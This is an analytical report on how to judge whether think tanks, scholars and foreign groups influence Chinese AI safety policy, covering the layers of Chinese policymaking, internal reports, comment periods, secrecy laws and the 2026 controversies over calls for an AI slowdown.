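# Assessing the influence of organisations that engage with Chinese AI policy

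## What would it mean to influence Chinese AI policy, and who tries to?

China was among the first countries to write binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2021 it regulated recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in online feeds. It added rules on synthetic images, audio and video in 2022, and on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in 2023. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, concluded that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the leading regulator of online content, data and AI, was the main force behind these first rules, and that their overriding purpose was to control information. Since then, Chinese officials have also begun to write about the dangers of the most advanced systems, including "loss of control", in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it.

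Several organisations in China and abroad want that concern to grow or to take a particular form. They brief officials, draft technical proposals, test models and bring Chinese and foreign scientists together. Funders and participants care whether this work changes what the Chinese government does, but that is hard to find out because much of the deliberation happens out of public view.

### Access, uptake and influence

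In a hypothetical case, an organisation spends an hour presenting research on loss of control to an engineer who is drafting a national standard on AI safety. Eight months later, the standards committee publishes a draft that includes a warning about loss of control. The organisation had *access*, meaning contact with people who make or advise on policy. There was also *uptake*, meaning that an idea or wording of the organisation's appeared in an official text, whatever the cause. *Influence* is a stronger claim. It means a difference in a policy's content, timing or priority that would not have occurred without the organisation's action. If the engineer had already read the research, or a superior had already asked for the warning, the organisation had access and uptake but no influence.

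In practice, it is hard to know whether an organisation caused a particular warning to appear in a draft AI safety standard. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, would issue such a standard. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), TC260's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed standards, with over 350 representatives of more than 200 organisations present. All of them had some form of access, but very few can have been decisive for any one sentence. AI safety was also rising on Beijing's agenda, which a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributed largely to the development of the technology itself, and secondarily to groups within China that raised the issue and got some traction with the leadership. Either cause would produce the same warning in the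 draft.

A group can also have influence when none of its ideas are visibly adopted. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, pointed out that a group may spend its effort preventing something worse. If a company had pressed the engineer to delete an existing warning and the briefing persuaded him to keep it, the text would show no sign of the briefing's influence.

Dür defined influence more broadly than the definition above, as a causal relation between an actor's preferences and outcomes. On that definition a group can have influence without doing anything, because officials anticipate its reaction. Dür suspected that the European Commission treats farm lobbies this way. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) explored the same possibility by surveying interest group leaders in eight European polities, including leaders of groups that hardly lobby. The narrower definition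 is better for organisations that work on AI safety in China, because few of them have the economic weight that would make a ministry anticipate their wishes, and the practical question is whether their work makes a difference.

### The ladder of policy documents

"Chinese AI policy" covers documents that vary widely in force. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on a report by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, arranged them from harder measures to softer ones. The harder measures include binding regulations like the three described above, which require developers to register their algorithms with the government and carry out safety self-assessments. A newer regulation forbids companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). A general AI law would rank higher still. The government announced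 plans for one in 2023, and scholars have written their own drafts, but the legislature has so far chosen to add AI provisions to existing laws instead. *AI Safety in China #23* describes one such revision as mainly a policy signal that creates no new duties for developers.

National standards rank below the regulations. Many are formally voluntary but can matter a good deal in practice. Ng noted, for example, that the compulsory self-assessments largely followed a TC260 technical document. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and recommended measures, carries even less force. TC260 first issued it in September 2024 and updated it a year later, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). The newsletter archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists coverage of a third version in September 2026.

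Leaders' speeches and Communist Party resolutions are hard to place on the ladder because they impose nothing on developers directly, yet every ministry takes its direction from them. When Xi Jinping said in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, he set a goal and, in Sheehan's account, left the details to others. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which gives officials further latitude.) In July 2024 a plenary meeting of the party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, which Ng counted among the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders. Sheehan thought that no regulation would contradict Xi's stated wishes, but that scholars and companies have had real room to argue over the rest. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) put more emphasis on the limits of that debate, which it attributed to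 the party's plans for AI as a source of national strength. On either account, outside organisations are more likely to affect the details of a policy than its direction.

Finally, there are diplomatic positions, such as the Global AI Governance Action Plan from the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), a government-backed event held each July in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference found detailed safety proposals in the plan but no clear path to carrying them out.

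A change at one stage of policymaking often fails to reach the next. In February 2024 TC260's technical document advised providers of generative AI to watch for the long-term risks of deception, self-replication, self-modification, and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. The committee then began turning the document into a national standard, but the first draft, in May, omitted those risks. In September the committee published its framework, which discussed them at length. Evidence that an organisation influenced the February document would therefore not show that it influenced the draft standard.

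Documents from different parts of the state diverge even more. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on 10 September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. Four days later, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate about AI danger as "fear-mongering". That debate included American companies' calls for a coordinated slowdown, so the two statements do not strictly conflict, but a reader could not reliably infer either one from the other. *AI Safety in China #24* found a similar spread. An official white paper on arms control discussed the risk of combining AI with dual-use chemicals but not other AI-driven weapons risks, while a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control and ranked it a medium-to-low priority.

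Part of the explanation is that these bodies have different jobs and compete with one another. Another part may be the burden on companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules, and has stayed involved through TC260's yearly framework updates. A warning in a voluntary framework places little burden on companies, so getting one included is easier and less of an achievement.

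### Who tries

Concordia AI, which describes itself as a social enterprise, is the best-known independent organisation in this field inside China. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former investment banker who, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), is also affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Britain. Oxford AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a staff profile, lists work with the United Nations, the international AI safety summits and "Track 2" dialogues, in which non-officials from different countries discuss matters their governments also deal with. Neither profile names the organisation's funders. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) could not establish how much money reaches independent safety researchers in China.

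Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of advanced models, hosts a forum at WAIC and reports each year on the state of AI safety in China. It also shares information abroad. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reported that Concordia AI staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026 on China's approach, and that American researchers were keen to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. Its newsletter is one of the fullest English-language records of Chinese AI safety policy, so anyone assessing Concordia AI relies partly on information from the organisation itself.

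A second route into policy runs through institutes led by prominent Chinese scholars. One is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, whose director, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. Scholars in this position can advise officials as colleagues and speak abroad as scientists. In February 2025, some of them helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

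State think tanks are closer still. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) operates under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Sheehan found that its specialists had worked closely with the CAC on AI governance. CAICT writes long reports on AI risk. According to the translation newsletter ChinAI, it also invited Chinese companies in 2026 to submit their models for safety assessments that end in a certificate. Few independent groups could offer anything comparable.

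Outside China, the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, studies Chinese policy using Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. Sheehan's paper came out of this initiative. Much of its work is meant to explain China to policymakers elsewhere, and any effect on Beijing would be indirect, through conversations with Chinese scholars or through what those scholars read. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in 2023, bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on joint statements about AI risk. The dialogues get their standing from these scientists, some of whom advise their governments, rather than from the organisers who arrange the meetings.

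Influence is harder to define for the insiders in this group, because they help write the policy themselves. The CAC often drafts regulations with the help of scholars from ministry think tanks. The leadership of TC260's AI safety working group, as listed in *AI Safety in China #26*, includes a vice-chair from CAICT and another from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. If a CAICT employee helps to write a standard that reflects CAICT's views, it is unclear whether CAICT has influenced the state or the state has merely written a standard. One can still ask whether the text would have differed under another vice-chair, but access is not evidence of influence here, because it comes with the job. Zhang (2025), in *Navigating the In‐Between Space*, compared CAICT with a security studies centre at Tsinghua University and described both as "boundary brokers" that connect government,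 companies and academia. Zhang found that they exert influence in subtly different ways because their ties to the state differ.

The same blurring affects organisations outside the state. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the working group, and at its first meeting he called for anticipating frontier risks. His lab had earlier written a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* noted. The collaboration may have shaped Zhou's thinking, or he may equally have agreed to it because he already thought that way. If he did already think that way, Concordia AI would have had little influence on a warning in a later standard.

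### How to assess influence

Political scientists have wrestled with this problem for decades, mostly in Europe and the United States. Dür grouped their methods into three.

The simplest way to assess influence is to survey the groups themselves, their peers or outside experts about who had it. Surveys can pick up every channel at once, including private ones, but they measure perceptions, and they work only if respondents know the answer and have no reason to distort it. Often they do have a reason, since a group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. In European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained that they were weaker than the other. Outside experts do not fully avoid this problem because the field is so small. For example, Ng of Concordia AI and Scott Singer of Carnegie's China AI Initiative both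 contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Another method compares the outcome with what the organisation wanted. In a version that Dür describes, the score is the distance between the organisation's ideal and the government's initial position, minus the distance between that ideal and the final position. For example, if how seriously a standard treats loss of control is rated from 0 to 10, and the organisation wants 8, the first draft is at 2 and the final text is at 6, the score is |8 − 2| − |8 − 6| = 4. Researchers can use this method without knowing what happened in private, which is a large advantage in China, but they need a reliable statement of what the organisation wanted and a way to rule out other causes. A rival group that wanted 9 and did nothing to influence the standard would also score 4, so Dür expected the method to overestimate influence.

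Process tracing, the most common method in the European research Dür reviewed, tests a causal claim by looking for the evidence that each step should have left. In the invented case, those steps might be the briefing, a note by the engineer, a revised draft, a committee discussion and the published text. Done well, the method lets a researcher weigh rival explanations. It requires documents or interviews for every step, and Dür warned that it tends to underestimate influence because researchers can mistake a missing record for a lack of influence. That error is especially likely in China, where outsiders cannot see some stages of policymaking.

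Researchers do not always agree on what counts as influence. Dür cites a study of an oil shipping forum that blocked a European compensation fund it had strongly opposed. The study's author thought the forum was not very influential because it had affected only technical questions, but Dür objected that it got what it wanted. Much of the argument over Chinese AI standards also concerns technical wording, so the same disagreement will come up there.

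Dür recommended combining methods so that their biases offset one another. Researchers must still judge how much each piece of evidence is worth, and they can do this with the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if influence occurred divided by the probability of seeing it if none did. Suppose the words "loss of control" would appear in the draft with probability 0.9 if the briefing had swayed the engineer, and 0.6 if it had not, because the topic was already current. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which barely favours influence. If the draft instead repeated an odd definition found only in the organisation's slides, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.02, giving a ratio of 20.

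## Which parts of Chinese policymaking are hidden from outsiders?

A likelihood ratio depends on what an outsider could expect to see if influence had occurred, and in China that varies with the stage of policymaking. The government publishes the drafts and final texts of many rules, but little of the advice officials receive during the process and even less of their discussions of it.

Sheehan described the making of an AI regulation as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is the policy's real-world roots, meaning an event that creates a problem. The views of Xi Jinping and the ideology of the Communist Party then define what kind of problem it is and rule out some answers. Scholars, companies, journalists and think tanks argue over solutions in the "world of ideas", and party and government bodies turn some of their proposals into a text. A regulation often moves back and forth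 between these layers. Sheehan built the model by working backwards from finished regulations, so it better explains how ideas got into them than why others dropped out.

### One regulation from idea to final text

The 2023 regulation on generative AI passed through all four layers in less than a year. Its origin was entirely public. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after China finalised its rules on synthetic images, audio and video. CAC officials decided those rules were already inadequate. The officials had written them with deepfakes in mind, and a conspicuous label is more useful on a fake video than on a chatbot's answer. The rules also covered only services provided over the internet.

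Outsiders could see the result of that decision but not who had pressed for it. Many Chinese regulators publish a yearly list of the rules they intend to write, as State Council regulations require. The CAC did not, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). Outsiders may therefore first learn of a measure when the draft appears, and by then officials may already have taken the advice that mattered most.

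At the level of Xi and party ideology, speeches and resolutions are public, but the discussions behind them are not. Sheehan's view that Xi left the details of AI regulation to others rests partly on the fact that state media had not described him as directing it, as they often do in other fields, and partly on the rules' lack of the uncompromising approach typical of his interventions. The media's silence is reasonable evidence, because they have every reason to report Xi's personal involvement, but it does not rule out a private instruction. RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* explains that leaders debate new official phrases in internal documents and publish them only once they have at least the appearance of consensus, so outsiders can study the chosen phrase but rarely see the alternatives.

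The debate in the world of ideas was much easier to follow. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that required both training data and chatbot output to be "true and accurate", a standard that no developer knew how to meet. Scholars, companies and policymakers argued in workshops and articles about how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry. Sheehan found the debate over AI rules "unusually lively and open". He suggested this was because the questions were technical and new, and because ministries and state-owned companies did not yet have interests to defend. Companies were also lobbying at the time, and outsiders can read the articles but not the notes of the lobbying meetings.

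The final text, which came out that summer, was significantly less restrictive. Outsiders can compare it with the draft line by line, but they cannot tell from the comparison who caused the changes. The CAC usually brings in other ministries as co-signatories between the draft and the final version, so the ministries may bargain over the text while the public sends in comments and scholars publish criticism. A senior leader may also have told the CAC to go easier on industry.

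### Internal reports and leaders' comments

Some of the most important advice never enters public debate. Officials receive it in restricted internal reference reports (*neican*), and a leader who reads one may write a comment on it (*pishi*) that starts policy work. *The CCP's Neican/Pishi Model* (Tsai, 2015) named this pattern, and *Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao, 2022) describes how it works, drawing on interviews with officials and academics.

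Until the early 2010s, most people who wrote these reports for leaders worked for the party, the government or Xinhua, the state news agency. That left leaders poorly informed, because local governments obstructed reports about their own failings and researchers inside ministries tended to favour their ministry. Officials began to approach university scholars for reports, and staff at large private companies and social organisations now write them as well. Writers may choose the subject or answer a request. Reports are normally no longer than about 6,000 words. They introduce a problem, propose a solution and name the bodies that should act, and they don't need a literature review or supporting evidence.

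The author then needs a channel. A scholar can submit through a university, a local party office, Xinhua, or one of the "direct reporting points" that send information straight to the party's Central General Office, which handles the leaders' paperwork. There were more than 200 of these points in 2017, according to Tsai (2026) in *Reshaping the State*. They are meant to stop lower levels of the bureaucracy from filtering information on its way up. Other channels are more limited. For example, the General Office in the province-level region of Guangxi is normally allowed to send only two items a day to Beijing.

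Staff at the Central General Office select reports, edit them and compile them into internal journals for particular leaders. Fewer people may read the more confidential material. According to The China Story, one well-known serial originally went only to members of the Central Committee and of the party's provincial standing committees, while top-secret material generally goes to Politburo members and provincial party secretaries. An official told Zhao that tens of thousands of reports reach the Central General Office each year and that the top leader comments on only a few hundred.

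A leader's written comment can express an attitude, approve a proposal or tell a particular office what to do, and officials then give the matter priority, according to China Media Project's *Written Comments*. The effect depends heavily on the wording. One scholar Zhao interviewed had received comments on two reports. One comment asked staff to pass the report to a named official and have a named department address it, and ministries quickly began an investigation. The other asked "the relevant departments" to study the report, and little happened. So even proof that a leader commented on a report would not prove that the report changed a policy.

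Scholars have strong reasons to write for this system. Some institutions pay up to 100,000 yuan for a report that draws a comment from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, about as much as an average academic earned in 2018. Universities may count such a comment as equal to a paper in a top-ranked international journal. Zhao found that universities submitted 8,166 reports to government bodies in 2011 and 25,805 in 2019, and that the recipients accepted 11,539 of the 2019 reports. These totals are public, but the editing, circulation and leaders' comments are classified. A scholar's employer may know that a report succeeded even though readers of the scholar's published work do not know it exists.

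The party also tolerates franker criticism in these reports than in public, which gives scholars a reason to save their most useful arguments for the reports. Zhao concluded that the reports' policy influence is "hard to trace". Communication is mostly one-way, so a scholar might be unable to tell an interviewer whether a report had any effect.

A foreign organisation would be a step further away. Suppose a Chinese scientist attends a dialogue on loss of control, goes home and writes an internal report about it. A leader's comment then prompts the CAC to take up the subject. The organisers would see only the CAC's eventual document, not the report that connected it to their meeting. They could also overestimate their influence, because leaders use comments to commission research as well as to respond to it. If a leader had asked the scientist for the report, the leader's interest came first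 and the dialogue may have supplied only some of the detail.

Some internal reports do become public, often decades later. Wang's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* describes a letter that four scientists sent to the Central Committee in March 1986, urging China to keep up with strategic technologies. Deng Xiaoping wrote on it that the matter called for a swift decision. More than 200 experts spent the next six months on a plan, which became the 863 Program, a national programme of high-technology research. The letter, the comment and the programme are all known, so the case for influence is strong. But all six of Wang's cases are successes, so they cannot show how often such advice works. One of them is a 1993 report that Wang co-wrote, and by his account six of its seven recommendations became policy.

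### Private advice and public praise

The same scholars and think tanks often speak in public, but for a different purpose. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a 2024 analysis by the German China research institute MERICS, counted more than 1,900 active Chinese think tanks, most of them public bodies. The government expects them to advise it in private and to explain and promote its policies in public. Think tanks inside the party and government have the most direct effect on policy, and their staff may discuss it quite critically among themselves, but outsiders do not hear those discussions. Much of the research by the foreign ministry's think tank, the China Institute of International Studies, never becomes public, and its public report series has become more limited since 2018.

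Statements to foreigners must also match the official line, including those at Track 2 dialogues. MERICS therefore treated public views as an "imperfect proxy" for the debate inside the system. Even dissent is hard to interpret. Some Chinese scholars have publicly criticised Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and MERICS offered three possible explanations: they were being brave, the state tolerated them because they were useful, or the state had arranged the message. The same three explanations are possible when a Chinese scientist warns at a conference abroad about losing control of AI. Personal conviction is more likely in that case, because party leaders have themselves called for AI safety oversight, but for the same reason, outsiders can learn little from the warning about any disagreement in Beijing.

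### What happens to public comments

It is hard for outsiders to follow what happens to comments on draft rules after they are submitted. Organisations can use a comment period to ask for specific changes to a published draft. The CAC usually allows 30 days for comments, though sometimes fewer, and collects them directly and through a Ministry of Justice website. A 2018 essay in The Regulatory Review pointed out that China's revised rulemaking procedures did not oblige officials to respond to comments, and concluded that nobody could observe or assess how far comments influenced the final rules.

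Some government bodies do more than the procedures require. *Notice the Comment?* (Balla, Wan and colleagues, 2022) found that 16 of 58 bodies (26 central ministries and 32 local governments) posted on their websites both the comments, at least in summary, and their responses. Local governments responded more than ministries did. The CAC was not in the sample, so the study does not establish how it treats submissions on AI.

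A published response to comments may reveal very little. In 2019 the Ministry of Transport announced that it had received 221 comments on a draft about river traffic and planned to adopt 53 and reject 167, which leaves one unaccounted for. It listed the main topics but did not explain which provisions would change or why. *Rulemaking in China*, by USCBC, an association of American companies that do business there, likewise lists unpublished comments and missing feedback among the weaknesses of the process.

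Researchers can learn something about influence when they can see the public comments. A study cited by Balla and colleagues found that, after a 2008 public consultation on health care reform, the government was more likely to change a provision when more comments had asked for the change. That is better evidence than a comparison of two drafts, though officials may also have agreed with the popular demands from the start. For an AI rule, an organisation could publish its own submission for others to compare with the final text, but without the other submissions, no one could check whether fifty companies had asked for the same thing.

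### Secret meetings and cautious interviewees

Meetings at the top of the system are the hardest to see. The CAC is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a party body that Xi chairs and that presumably settles overall policy. DigiChina found that Chinese sources had not reported any meetings of this body in the four years after the party made it a commission in 2018. Its membership was also unclear. In 2022 the CAC listed some 30 people who belonged either to this commission or to another one, without indicating which.

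The party considers the ranking of departments within high-level policy groups too sensitive to publish, so researchers sometimes have to work from small clues. In June 2014, state television broadcast a meeting of the group responsible for economic policy, and Tsai used the seating plan to study how the group was organised.

China's disclosure regulations give outsiders little help. They require government agencies to disclose information, but the Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that they generally do not cover documents from party organisations, or those that the party issues jointly with the government. The State Council's view is that bodies with both a party name and a government name, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), should follow the regulations when they act as government agencies. As of 2022, however, the CAC issued no annual disclosure report and its website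 offered no way to request information. When it fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion that year, it withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

Interviews can fill some of these gaps. Zhao spoke to six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators, found through personal contacts and their recommendations. The officials all worked in city or provincial party offices, far below the leaders whose comments matter most for national AI policy. Tsai interviewed staff of the Central General Office but identified them only by letters, and one of Tsai's interviewees asked for even the time and place of the interview to be kept secret. Such precautions are necessary, but they prevent other researchers from checking an account with the same people. Those who agree to talk may also differ from those who refuse.

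MERICS reported that Chinese think tank staff must pass increasingly restrictive approval procedures before they meet foreigners or travel abroad, and that they risk their careers or even their safety if they stray too far from the official position. The revised Anti-Espionage Law's broad controls on data add to the risk. So when an official declines to credit a foreign organisation in an interview, it may just be out of caution.

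### What the gaps do to the evidence

The Chinese state chooses much of what becomes visible about its policymaking, so the public record is not a representative sample. Earlier research cited by Balla and colleagues found that government bodies hold comment periods more often on local matters and on policies without geopolitical sensitivities. Leaders' comments also become public when someone benefits from disclosing them. In 2018 a private think tank in Shenzhen submitted a report that received a comment from Xi and helped shape the plan for the region around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. Shenzhen's party secretary then discussed Xi's comment in a newspaper interview, since it strengthened the city's position.

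For AI, this probably makes influence over a labelling rule easier to detect than influence over military uses or over whether to slow the development of advanced models. Ranking organisations by their public traces would also partly measure how openly they work, because one that publishes articles and comments on drafts will leave more traces than one that works through internal reports, even if the second changes policy more.

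Public debate may even be most active on the questions where it has the least influence. Scholars can speak freely about questions that leaders consider minor, and think tanks publicly support decisions that leaders have already made. Sheehan's work is the best evidence that AI policy doesn't follow this pattern, because he could often trace provisions in the early regulations to scholars and think tanks. But he attributed the open debate of 2023 partly to the absence of entrenched interests. AI has since become far more important to the economy and to relations with the United States, so those conditions may no longer hold.

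The system is also more open than its reputation suggests. For *Diffusion or Abandonment*, Balla and Xie audited dozens of ministries and provincial governments in 2014 and again in 2021. They found that comment periods had spread and lasted, but doubted that the practice yet amounted to more than a "veneer of transparency". In *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party*, Horsley (2018) saw progress in the same reforms, even though the reforms also added party approval to the procedures. The CAC often publishes commentaries by named experts alongside a new rule, and TC260 publishes drafts of its standards and plans for future ones. Outsiders know only from those drafts that the long-term risks in TC260's February 2024 document were missing from the draft standard in May.

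Finding no trace of influence is stronger evidence against it at the more open stages of policymaking. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% belief that an organisation had influence, and would find no trace 95% of the time if it had none. If the organisation had proposed specific wording for a TC260 standard, its influence would probably show in the published drafts, and might go unseen only 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio for finding no trace is then 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32, and the evaluator's belief should fall from 30% to about 12%. If the organisation had instead tried to persuade leaders to take loss of control more seriously, an evaluator searching for a leader's comment might miss its influence 80% of the time. The ratio is then 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84, and the belief should fall only to about 27%.

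## Why do organisations and officials avoid claiming credit?

Some evidence of influence is missing because the people involved choose not to leave it. An organisation that changed a Chinese policy could remove much of the uncertainty by announcing it and explaining how, but this could harm the officials and scholars who took the advice and reduce the organisation's chances of being useful again. In 2026, close contact with Chinese experts also became a political liability in the United States.

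### Three Chinese laws

Since January 2017, a Chinese law has placed foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs) under police supervision. To work in mainland China, a foreign NGO must either register an office with the police, which requires an approved official sponsor, or have a Chinese partner file notice of a temporary activity, which may last up to a year. Registered offices submit their plans every year and report afterwards on what they did and spent. The police may question their staff, inspect their premises and look into their bank accounts.

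The law also bars foreign NGOs from conducting or funding "political activities", a term it doesn't define. Technical advice on an AI standard may well not count as political. But a foreign organisation that publicly claimed to have changed government policy would risk prompting the police to examine whether its work was political.

Chinese partners also run a risk. People who knowingly cooperate with an unregistered foreign NGO, or take its money, face up to ten days' detention in serious cases. Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities or scientific institutes come under separate rules, so everyone involved has a reason to describe a meeting as a scientific exchange rather than an attempt to shape policy.

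The best-known case involving the NGO law is that of Michael Kovrig, a Canadian who worked for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. Chinese state security officers detained him in December 2018. Two days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the group had not registered in China and that its staff would be breaking the law if they worked there. Kovrig spent more than a thousand days in custody. Canada saw the detention as retaliation for its arrest of a Huawei executive, so the ministry could cite the NGO law even though it was probably not the real reason.

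The revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023, extended coverage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", a phrase it does not define. It applies to Chinese citizens who supply such material to any foreign organisation, not only to spy agencies. A few months before the revision took effect, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. That May, state television showed raids on Capvision, a consultancy that paid Chinese specialists to talk to clients. Both cases concerned commercial research rather than AI safety, but a Chinese engineer deciding how much to tell a foreign visitor about a draft standard could easily see a resemblance to their own situation.

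A revised state secrets law followed in May 2024. State secrets already included confidential matters in major policy decisions. The revision added a duty to protect "work secrets", meaning information that officials produce or obtain in their jobs that is not a state secret but would have some adverse effect if leaked. Staff who handle state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and their travel and employment remain restricted for a period after they leave the post.

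To prove that a briefing changed a standard, an organisation would want to show an earlier draft, the minutes of a meeting or a message from the official who made the change. Under this law, any of these might be a work secret. Publishing the proof could therefore be more dangerous than making the claim, and an organisation that is careful to protect its contacts may be able to offer only an unsupported assertion.

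None of the three laws forbids contact with foreigners, and the government invites foreigners to AI conferences. But the laws are vague, which matters more than the number of prosecutions because a scholar cannot know which conversation will later look suspicious.

### How an idea becomes foreign

Officials and scholars are worse off if they appear to promote a foreign idea, even when it causes no legal trouble. Colleagues who dislike a proposal can attack its foreign origin instead of debating its merits. A scholar whose views seem to come from abroad may have more difficulty getting the next travel request approved. Officials and scholars also gain little from sharing credit, because superiors reward officials for carrying out the leadership's wishes, and scholars earn much of their recognition through internal reports that the public never sees. Later official accounts played down foreign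 advice even on the economic reforms of the 1980s.

Events in September 2026 showed how quickly an idea can become associated with one country. On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the heads of three American AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, called on developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. China's foreign ministry made its "fear-mongering" remark on Monday 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also warned that day that confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

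It is not obvious which idea Guo was rejecting. The remarks Xinhua quoted do not mention a slowdown. Amodei's essay had also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) described the ministry's response as an answer to the essay's call for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. The American government was not proposing a slowdown either. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, noted that when asked about slowing the industry, President Trump insisted that the United States keep its lead over China.

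Chinese officials were also still worried about AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that the minister of state security published an essay the same weekend on six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. The experts in Chen's article argued that no "winner" of an AI race could escape the dangers and that major powers should cooperate. Less than two weeks later, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held a dialogue on AI. Concern about AI was acceptable in Beijing throughout, but a particular remedy became harder to defend once it had appeared in the same essay as an argument for keeping advanced chips from China.

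The distrust extended beyond officials. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu described being trapped in a "cruel arms race" that would end his career, which is close to the problem a coordinated slowdown is meant to solve. But he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

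If a Chinese scholar had sent officials an internal report on Friday 11 September recommending that China explore a coordinated slowdown, by Monday evening it would have looked like support for an American executive who wanted to restrict China's chips. The scholar might have reached the conclusion independently. In April, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance had talked about a statement on stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which he linked to himself, another Chinese scholar and an American physicist. A foreign organisation that had helped with the report would still have had strong reasons to keep quiet about it, and the scholar would have had stronger ones.

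### The American accusations of 2026

Zeng made that remark on 29 April 2026, at a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted at the US Capitol. The panel itself became a political dispute. Zeng and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, joined online from China. The other two speakers were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), all four agreed that prominent warnings about human extinction were not overstated. Xue called the idea of a race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative".

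The panel drew criticism before it began. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* described Xue as a professor at "CCP-funded" (Chinese Communist Party-funded) Tsinghua. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported Sanders's reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones.

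The most serious charge came on 18 May from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes bitcoin and American leadership in computing. Its *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) described a campaign against American data centres by Chinese and Russian state media, foreign billionaires' foundations, and non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. It called the panel the "culmination" of this campaign and argued that Xue and Zeng were not independent academics, because they had official roles and had appeared for years in Chinese state media.

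Much of the material behind the charge is public. Xue is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, and both men have written for state outlets or given them interviews. Chinese state media have covered the cost of American data centres. The institute did not document any instruction from Beijing to either man about the panel, or any link between them and the non-profits' funding. According to the institute's own chronology, Sanders had also introduced his bill for a moratorium on new data centres a month before the panel, which limits what the panel could have achieved.

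The institute got at least one date wrong, placing a February 2025 interview with Xue less than three months before the panel when the gap was over fourteen months. It also wrote that on the panel Xue repeated his criticism of American export controls. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* transcribed Xue's and Zeng's remarks, which don't mention export controls or data centres. Xue spoke of finding "safe zones" for cooperation, including work on safety standards. Zeng's talk of stopping superintelligence comes closer to the charge, because stopping it would slow American companies, though it would slow Chinese ones too.

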